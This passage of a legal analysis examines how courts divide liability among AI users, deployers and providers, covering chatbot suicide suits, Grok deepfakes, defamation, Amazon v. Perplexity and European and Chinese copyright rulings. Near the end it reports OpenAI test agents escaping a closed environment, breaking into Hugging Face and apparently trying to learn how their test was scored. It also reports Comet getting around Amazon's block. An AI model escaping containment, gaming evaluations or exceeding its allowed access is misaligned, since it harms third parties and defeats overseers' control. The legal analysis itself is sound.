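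Responsibility for a shooting is harder to divide, since a jury might put nearly all the blame on the gunman. Some states don't let juries divide blame this way. In 1997, Florida's Supreme Court held that businesses sued over a shooting in a store's parking lot could not reduce their share of liability by blaming the gunman, because the law did not compare carelessness with an intentional crime. A 2023 statute changed this for many property owners, but it does not clearly cover chatbot companies.

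An *intervening cause* can end the provider's liability. Courts call someone's later act a *superseding* cause if it is so independent and unexpected that blaming the earlier carelessness would be unfair. They have often treated suicide and deliberate crimes as superseding causes. The main exception is an act that the defendant had a duty to guard against. For example, a hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone cannot use the patient's suicide as an excuse.

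The families' cases may depend on this exception. If OpenAI had a duty to design ChatGPT with vulnerable users in mind, a user's suicide is the kind of harm that duty was meant to prevent. If it had no such duty, OpenAI can argue that the user's decision broke the chain of causation. The conversation logs will be important evidence for both sides, since they may show the chatbot repeatedly recommending a crisis line but encouraging harmful behavior at other times.

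### Grok and the nudify sites

The user is usually to blame for a sexual deepfake. Someone picks a photograph of a real woman, asks for a version without her clothes and often sends the result to other people. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X publicly replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women, and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same thread.

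California's attorney general and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations in January. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York that month. Other women brought a proposed class action in California. A judge there let them use pseudonyms because they reasonably feared retaliation (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). These procedural rulings don't decide whether xAI is liable.

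Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so xAI can argue under *Taamneh* that it gave abusers the same service as everyone else. But xAI's software made each picture and put it online, which helped the abusers much more directly than Twitter helped ISIS. Once the abuse was international news, xAI could not plausibly deny knowing in general that it was happening. The women could argue that when help is this direct, they need little further proof of intent. They could also argue that xAI itself wronged them by making and posting the pictures, in which case the users' guilt would not excuse xAI.

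"Nudify" services are easier cases because their main purpose, removing clothes from photographs, is evidence of intent. They resemble the morphine distributor more than a social network. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had attracted over 200 million visits in six months. Several of the sites have since gone offline.

Victims of these services have difficulty finding a defendant who can pay. In 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the operators of the app ClothOff after a boy at her school allegedly used it on a picture of her taken when she was 14. The boy is an obvious wrongdoer but is unlikely to have much money, and the operators are abroad.

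Legislatures have begun to make such suits easier. California now lets a victim sue someone who recklessly aids the making or sharing of deepfake pornography, a lower standard than *Taamneh*'s. Minnesota went further and banned apps and websites that let users make sexualized images of people without their consent. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, and companies behind these services can be fined $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

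xAI challenged the Minnesota law with the support of the US Justice Department. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while the case continues. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes his view that prohibiting "the provision of AI tools to users who create such images" responds directly to the harm. Minnesota had concluded that pursuing users after the pictures existed was not enough. A picture can reach a whole school before anyone identifies who made it.

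### What the Take It Down Act requires

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 places responsibility on users and platforms instead. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. The penalty is up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image can also be a crime.

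The 48-hour removal duty for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both duties, and the Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that fails to comply.

The Act leaves gaps that matter for Grok. It criminalizes publishing, so a user who makes a picture of an adult and keeps it commits no offense under this law. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, but many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. It is also unclear who publishes a picture when a user requests it and Grok posts it. Prosecutors could say that the user caused the publication, but the copyright cases on volition show that this is highly debatable.

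### Walters v. OpenAI

In defamation, by contrast, the user may be entirely innocent. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

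Defamation requires that a false statement reach at least one person other than its subject, and in Walters's case that person was Riehl. Riehl had done nothing wrong, so OpenAI could not be secondarily liable for his conduct. Walters instead sued OpenAI for making the statement itself.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had shown him warnings about errors and a message that it couldn't open the link he gave it. Walters had not shown fault, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them, and he offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no harm.

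OpenAI may not win the next case so easily. If a chatbot invented a fraud conviction for a dentist and patients left, the dentist would have losses to show, and the patients might not check the claim as Riehl did. The solar company Wolf River Electric makes a similar claim against Google, whose AI summary included a false statement that the state attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says that customers canceled contracts as a result.

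If courts apply the first ground in *Walters* too broadly, a provider could advertise its chatbot as a source of information and then rely on a line of small print to argue that nobody should believe it. The ruling is easier to defend on its facts, because Riehl had a copy of the real lawsuit and was suspicious from the start.

### What a plaintiff must prove about the provider

| Claim | Must a user have done wrong? | What the plaintiff must prove about the provider |
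|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Yes | It knowingly gave substantial help |
| Strict product liability | No | Its product had a defect that caused the injury |
| Negligence | No | It owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury |
| Defamation | No | It made a false factual statement and was at least negligent |
| State suit for deception | No | It misled people about its service |
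| Minnesota's nudification law | No | It let users make the banned images |

A plaintiff who can avoid proving what the provider knew will usually do so, because the evidence is in the provider's own files and may show only that software handled the request. But the plaintiff then has a harder argument to make about causation. Linda Hamilton knowingly helped a burglar, and that made her liable for a killing she knew nothing about. The Raine family, by contrast, does not have to show that OpenAI knew about Adam, but it must persuade a jury that a safer ChatGPT would have made a difference.

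## When an agent chooses the steps

A chatbot's answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. The fraudster in the earlier example still had to send the email that the chatbot wrote. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a user's goal, so it can act before anyone has looked at its plan. A person who tells an agent to buy toilet paper may see nothing until the order confirmation, after the agent has picked a store, logged in to an account, compared products and paid.

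The user also chooses less here than in most of the copyright examples. Someone who types "Darth Vader on a surfboard" at least names the character, but someone who asks an agent for cheap toilet paper may not know which websites it visited, or that one of them had banned the agent. The provider's staff did not choose those websites either. They built software that can run millions of errands and never saw this one, so the agent may take a harmful step that no person chose.

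In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply anti-hacking law to an AI agent, which was being used for shopping.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, the company behind the answer engine, also makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how it works when a user asks it to find something on Amazon:

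1. The user's browser loads a page from Amazon in the usual way.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, for example by opening a product page.

The Assistant depends on both the user's request and the servers' instructions, according to a passage from the opinion in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

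Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery, and that it put their passwords and payment details at risk. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* suggests the less flattering motive that Amazon designed its store to sell people more than they came for, and an agent buys only what the customer asked for.

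The companies also disagreed about disguising the agent. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the string used by Google's Chrome, which made the agent look like a human shopper. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

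Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

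On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win, because customers could not give Perplexity permission that Amazon had refused. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

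### The user "accesses" Amazon

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The judges considered two ways Perplexity might have done that.

In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity had not entered directly, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. It also had not entered by using the Assistant as a tool, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the wrongdoer either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organization, and the court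 called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for private suits, so the court applied the *rule of lenity* and resolved doubts in the defendant's favor. It worried that under Amazon's reading, a shopper could be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

The point about direct entry follows from how Comet works, but the point about tools is harder to defend because calling the Assistant a tool does not show whose tool it is. The user asks for toilet paper, and Perplexity's servers determine what to click. Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own, while Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The California claim should have been easier for Amazon, since that statute also covers a person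 who causes someone else's access. The court gave the same answer to both claims, although an instruction to click looks much like a cause of access.

The user started the task, owned the account and could stop the Assistant, all of which support the court's view. Similarly, a driver who follows a navigation app into a private parking lot is the one who enters it, even though the app chose every turn. The comparison is imperfect because Comet's users don't carry out the steps themselves, as the driver does.

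This is much like deciding who made a copy. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares the ruling with a case from 30 years earlier and finds that both required a volitional link between a person's conduct and what the machine did. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman was reminded of *Cablevision*. He expects courts to look closely at what each agent's provider does for its users and to hold the provider responsible once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. That would make litigation expensive and its results inconsistent.

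### The contrast with Facebook v. Power Ventures

Ten years earlier, the same court had ruled against a company in a similar position. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Users gave it their Facebook passwords, and in 2008 its software used Facebook to send their friends invitations to join Power. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

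The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing its access after the letter. According to Mondaq's summary of the rule, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which can eject that person despite the friend's permission.

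Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a block, so Judge Chesney's reliance on this case is understandable. The Ninth Circuit distinguished it on two grounds. First, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. Second, the 2016 decision was mainly about authorization and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, assumed without much analysis that Power accessed Facebook. A lower court had more recently refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that only collected data Facebook's owner had already sent to the user. The Assistant did more than that extension, but Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's system either.

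Where the software runs could make a large difference to a provider, even though Amazon gets the same unwanted visits either way. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. A version of Comet built that way would look much more like Power Ventures.

### What the ruling left open

The court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorization, because its analysis ended at the question of access. The dispute over the browser identifier is therefore unresolved. If Comet identified itself as Chrome to evade a ban, that would help Amazon show that Perplexity knew it was unwelcome. Techdirt points out that browsers and privacy tools routinely withhold or change this information, so the practice proves little without a ban.

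The ruling was also a prediction about who would win, before trial and on a limited record. The judges wrote that they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort and whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one that gains access.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the ruling depends on the court's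 understanding of which computers communicated with each other.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with users. That same month, Amazon used those terms to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

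The customer is the one who made that agreement, so a ruling that protects Perplexity may leave its users more exposed. Techdirt thinks fear of public backlash may be all that keeps Amazon from pursuing them. Amazon would also recover little by suing over one order of toilet paper, and closing the customer's account is cheaper. A hacking claim against a customer looks weak because the customer has a password and is entitled to see the account.

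### When a principal answers for an agent

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the *principal*, and under that person's control. A principal can be liable for an agent's wrong in several situations:

- The principal told the agent to do the act, or approved it afterward with knowledge of the facts.
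- The agent is an employee and did the act as part of the job, even if the employer had forbidden it.
- The agent seemed to an outsider to have authority, as when a sales representative lies to a customer.
- The principal was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

A principal is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, meaning someone who decides how to do the work, such as a plumber.

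None of this applies directly to software. The Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. A program cannot agree to serve anyone, owe a duty of loyalty or pay damages. Legislators have still sometimes called software an "agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets an "electronic agent" form a contract for someone who never reviewed what it did, but the agent is only a means of making that person's contract.

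Treating software as a tool can lead to less liability than treating it as an employee. Employers pay even when they are not at fault, while someone who uses a tool usually pays for an injury only if they used it carelessly. A user who gave a reasonable instruction to a well-reviewed agent may not have been careless, and so may owe nothing, even though the agent can do much of what an employee would have done.

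Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that many legal rules depend on intent, which AI systems lack in the human sense, so a company could escape liability by replacing people with software. They would apply objective standards instead, without making AI a legal person. A court could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether it acted with reasonable care, and then hold the people and companies behind it to that standard.

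This approach would prevent a company from doing through software what it could not do through staff. But it does not determine who the agent's principal is. A user gives the agent its goal, a deployer writes its standing instructions and a provider trains the model, so each could plausibly be the principal. The approach also fits badly with a criminal statute such as the CFAA, because a court would be attributing an intention to a person who did not have it. Judges who apply the rule of lenity are unlikely to do that without legislation from Congress.

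### California's AB 316

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

California has since banned a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers users and deployers as well as providers.

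AB 316 matters most for causation. Without it, a company could argue that its agent's unexpected decision was a superseding cause, like a stranger's crime. Under AB 316, the company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. In practice, it may be hard to separate the banned argument from the permitted one about foreseeability, since an agent's independence is often the reason nobody predicted what it would do.

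The statute does not make anyone liable. An injured person must still prove every part of a claim, and the user, deployer and provider can still blame each other. As a state law, it cannot change what a plaintiff must prove under the federal Copyright Act or the CFAA.

### The supplier list

Suppose Ben, who runs a café, asks a purchasing app for a list of the cheapest paper cup suppliers. The deployer that sells the app built it on a provider's model. The app's agent finds a trade directory that charges $1,200 a year, signs up for a free trial in Ben's name and accepts terms that forbid bulk copying. Although nobody told it to copy the directory, it downloads all 8,000 entries, including reviews by the directory's editors, to the deployer's servers and sends Ben the 20 cheapest suppliers.

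The owner must first show that the agent copied something protected. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright does not protect the names and numbers in a phone book, only an original selection or arrangement of them. If the agent had copied just 20 names and prices, no one would be liable for infringement. The reviews are protected, but the deployer might have a fair use defense if it copied them only to extract the prices. If that defense fails, the likely results are these:

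| | Direct | Contributory | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (user) | Possible, though he did not choose the directory | **Not liable** | Unlikely, because he can't supervise the deployer's servers |
| Deployer | Most likely, because its servers made and kept the copy | **Not liable**, unless it promoted such copying | Possible if Ben is the copier |
| Provider | Possible if its own servers kept the text | **Not liable** | Possible, depending on its control and fees |

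The deployer resembles MP3tunes, whose service fetched album covers that its users had not requested. The deployer could reply that Ben gave the command, as a Cablevision subscriber did, but the subscriber chose which program to record. If the app had asked Ben whether to download the whole directory and he had clicked yes, he would look much more like the copier. As an innocent infringer, he might owe as little as $200.

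The provider's model chose the steps, much as Perplexity's servers did. Sending instructions may not make the provider the copier, but the model also had to read the directory to choose the steps, so the text of the reviews passed through the provider's servers. In *Cablevision*, the court disregarded data that the system held for about a second. A provider that stores its customers' requests for a month would find it harder to argue that this data should be disregarded too.

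No one is contributorily liable, because no one encouraged infringement and a purchasing app has many lawful uses. The result would change if the deployer had advertised "prices from paid directories, without the subscription".

For vicarious liability, the deployer has control because it can block websites and require approval before large downloads, but a flat monthly fee might not count as direct profit. The provider can refuse requests, although it may see only fragments of the task. Providers often charge by the amount of text their models process, so a provider might earn more when an agent reads 8,000 entries than when it reads 20. A court could treat that extra income as direct profit from the copying, or it could decide that customers pay for the agent's work and not for the directory.

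If a court decides that the agent's choice was no one's volitional act, there is no direct infringer, and every entry in the table becomes "not liable".

Hacking law could leave the same gap. Suppose the agent, working through a browser on Ben's computer, had guessed a password to get into the directory. Under *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Ben would probably be the one who accessed the directory, but he did not intend to break in. The companies whose software chose to break in would not have accessed it. If the agent ran on the deployer's servers instead, the deployer might have gained access, but the owner would still have to prove the deployer's intent.

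The owner's best claim against Ben may be breach of contract, since the agent accepted the directory's terms in his name. Such a claim can succeed even if a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Ben could argue that he never authorized the agent to accept such terms. If he had to pay, he would have a reasonable complaint against the deployer.

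### California v. OpenAI

The problem of dividing responsibility largely disappears when a provider runs its own agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Techdirt, they escaped a closed test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

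California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). No outside user was in Ben's position, because OpenAI built the model, set the goal and ran the test. California therefore does not need secondary liability to connect the company to the agents, and the dispute can focus on what OpenAI should have foreseen and how well it contained the agents.

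In a CFAA claim against OpenAI, access would be easier to prove than in Amazon's claim against Perplexity, but intent would be harder. OpenAI ran the agents itself, but no person there appears to have decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. Perplexity plainly wanted Comet to work on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit thought Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. Techdirt reports a general view that the lack of intent makes a CFAA violation by OpenAI unlikely. Robert Morris, whose worm disabled much of the early internet in 1988, was convicted even though he had not meant to do such damage, but he had meant the worm to enter other people's computers.

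AB 316 should prevent OpenAI from answering a state-law claim by saying that its agents acted on their own. But the statute refers to harm caused "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state, not the private company that the agents broke into. California may have to explain how that wording covers a suit on behalf of the public.

Anthropic later disclosed a similar incident, which shows a difficulty with judging an agent as if it were a person. According to Techdirt, some of the prompts described everything around Anthropic's models as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to real systems. A person told the same thing might reasonably have done what the models did. A court using Ayres and Balkin's approach would therefore have to examine how carefully Anthropic's staff set up the test.

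## How courts in Germany, Britain and China assign responsibility

American courts have not yet decided whether Perplexity or its users make the copies in Perplexity's answers. A court in Munich ruled on much the same argument and held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Other courts in Germany, Britain and China have divided responsibility differently. All of these courts considered who determined the content, what a statute counts as a copy, or whether the company took reasonable care, rather than applying the American intent test.

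### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to the Munich Regional Court's November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and ChatGPT answered without searching the web. It returned large parts of some songs and mixed real lines with invented ones in others. For "Männer", the real lines came to only 15 words, but the court thought they were original enough for copyright protection.

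OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because ChatGPT produces no lyrics without a prompt. The court replied, in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this."

The court had to consider the argument under two rights. One is the EU-law right to make a work available to the public. A company can infringe this right by giving the public access to a work, even if nobody uses that access. OpenAI had done so by letting anyone with an internet connection retrieve the lyrics. On this reasoning, it hardly matters that GEMA's own lawyers typed the prompts, although copyright owners in the United States have run into difficulties when their own lawyers did the prompting.

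The other is the right to copy. Here the court applied *Tatherrschaft*, a criminal law concept meaning control over the act. OpenAI had that control because it selected the training data and designed and trained the models. A user who asked for a song by its title triggered the copying but supplied none of the lyrics.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT to an online recorder for radio programs. German courts treat the user of such a recorder as the copier, much as a federal appeals court in New York did in *Cablevision*. The Munich court rejected the comparison because OpenAI's models are not recording devices and largely determined what the answers contained.

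Who made the copies also affected whether the copying was lawful. German law lets people make some copies for private use, so if users had made these copies, many of those users might not have infringed copyright. OpenAI could not rely on that exception because it applies only to natural persons.

The court left room for a different result when a user provokes an infringing output, since control could then pass to the user. It did not define provocation, but the facts suggest that the threshold is fairly high. The court considered the test prompts simple, even though some of the tests used custom versions of ChatGPT with instructions describing it as an expert that could reproduce any song correctly and in full.

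In July 2026 LG München I (2026) ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in a case where the user had supplied much more. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". GEMA complained that the resulting recordings copied the original music. It argued that lyrics affect only which syllables the singer stresses, so the tune must have come from the model. The court barred Suno from producing those outputs. The case resembles the earlier example of a user who uploads a picture of Darth Vader's helmet and gets back the rest of the costume. In both, the model added protected material that the user had not provided.

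GEMA's evidence against Suno had a weakness, because its testers repeated some prompts more often than most ordinary users would and then submitted the clearest examples. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". But GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs, and it needed only four attempts for "Mambo No. 5".

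Neither judgment is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reported in July that OpenAI's appeal was continuing and that the Suno ruling was not yet final.

If the OpenAI judgment stands, the company must keep the nine lyrics out of its models and answers, disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. To comply, providers may have to combine output filters with licenses or retraining, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. OpenAI claimed that withdrawing its models until the appeal hearing would cost it about 18 months of profits. The court replied that OpenAI had said it could train a new model in six months.

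The EU's highest court may soon decide a similar question for all member states. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher objects to Google's chatbot, Gemini, using the publisher's news articles as the basis for answers. According to IE-Forum, the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the EU court whether a chatbot's provider reproduces an article when a user's instruction matches or refers to the article's text.

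*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published on November 3, advises the EU court to concentrate on how Gemini answers questions about the news. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), Szpunar thinks Google's use of articles to answer users may breach copyright rules. The opinion does not bind the court, which does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

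### The German duty to check

German courts already had a rule for companies that host other people's material. Feng explains in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that a web host is usually not an accomplice to a user's wrong, because it does not intend to help. But if the host breaches a *Prüfpflicht*, a duty to check, a court can treat it as a *Störer*, or interferer, and order it to stop. The duty generally begins when the host learns of a specific violation, often through a complaint from the victim, and requires only what is technically feasible and economically reasonable.

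This is close to the rule that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Cox*, under which a party is liable if it knows of a wrong and fails to act. However, an interferer traditionally faces an injunction, not damages. Feng thinks recent European rulings have probably ended the interferer's special status in copyright law and allowed ordinary liability based on duties of care.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the duty to a company's own software in 2013. Google's autocomplete feature had suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The court held Google directly responsible for the suggestions, but required it to act only after it learned of the violation.

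The Kiel Regional Court was stricter in February 2024. A business information website used fully automated software to collect official notices about German companies and republish their information in a new form. The software attached a notice to the wrong company, so the website falsely reported that that company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets.

The court held the website's operator directly responsible, even without prior knowledge of the mistake, because the operator had deliberately used the software to answer searches and had adopted the notices' content as its own by combining and linking them. As in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the users had done nothing wrong, so only the operator's own liability was at issue.

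Feng objects that this standard could force providers to monitor every output, which might be impossible or far too expensive. The objection is strong for a chatbot, because nobody can list every output it might produce. It is weaker for the operator of the Kiel website, which published a narrow range of facts about identifiable companies and could have checked more carefully which company each notice concerned. The ruling was still subject to appeal when Feng wrote in 2025.

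Feng would instead require most public chatbot providers to act after a complaint from a victim or a trusted organization. Services with an especially high risk of infringement would have to look for problems themselves. Companies that only supply models to other businesses or release them as open source would generally have no such duties, because the businesses that build products with the models can better foresee how people will use them.

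This proposal assumes that a provider does not itself generate the infringing output. The Munich court later rejected that assumption for song lyrics. It found OpenAI at least negligent, partly because OpenAI had known since 2021 or earlier that its models could memorize training text. Feng's approach may still suit invented accusations better than memorized lyrics, because a provider can check an answer against a song in its training data but has no text to check a new falsehood against.

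### A different meaning of "secondary" in Britain

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for allegedly training the image model Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also abandoned its copyright claim over the model's outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes. The High Court therefore never decided whether Stability or its users would be responsible for a picture that copied a Getty photograph.

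Getty continued with a claim for "secondary infringement". Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that the claim relied on sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Under these sections, companies are liable for their own dealings with an *infringing copy*, such as importing or selling a pirated DVD, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. This differs from secondary liability in American law, which makes one party answer for another's infringement.

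Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain, so the claim did not depend on what users had asked the model to draw.

British law also holds people liable if they authorize someone else's infringement or take part in a common plan to infringe, and these rules are closer to American contributory liability. In 1988, however, the House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorized infringement by selling a double cassette deck that made it easy to copy tapes, a result much like that of the Betamax decision.

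On November 4, 2025, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the statute can be intangible, as Wilkins explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025). That point helped Getty, because companies distribute models as files, not physical goods. But the judge held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

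A week later, the Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the nine lyrics. Training had broken the lyrics into numerical parameters, but the court still considered them copied because a simple prompt could make them readable again. The two courts may have reached different conclusions partly because the evidence differed. GEMA had shown that the models could return particular lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs. The courts were also applying different statutes.

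Getty received permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it does not contain an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge's view that the issue has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing in 2026, but the court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

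The appeal could also affect users, because possessing an infringing copy for business purposes can be secondary infringement too. If Getty wins, a British design studio that downloaded Stable Diffusion could be liable for keeping the model once it had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy, even if it never generated a picture.

Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a Getty watermark. The judge held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The Munich court's reasoning was similar, although it concerned a different kind of right. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark finding, according to Mondaq's *Getty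 granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

### Ultraman in Guangzhou and Hangzhou

Chinese courts have assigned responsibility differently in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The difference depended largely on who had supplied the character.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The defendant was a deployer whose website offered a paid image generator built on another company's model. When the rights holder's testers asked for Ultraman, the website produced close likenesses. The court held that the deployer had itself infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character.

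The court ordered the deployer to block prompts until ordinary requests related to Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures. The deployer had already blocked some words, but users could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of Ultraman. Because the deployer had not trained the model, the court did not order it to remove Ultraman from the training data.

To decide whether the deployer also owed damages, the court considered whether it had been at fault. It named three duties of care that the deployer had neglected:

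- providing a channel for copyright owners to complain
- warning users, for instance in the terms of service, not to infringe other people's rights
- labeling pictures as AI-generated

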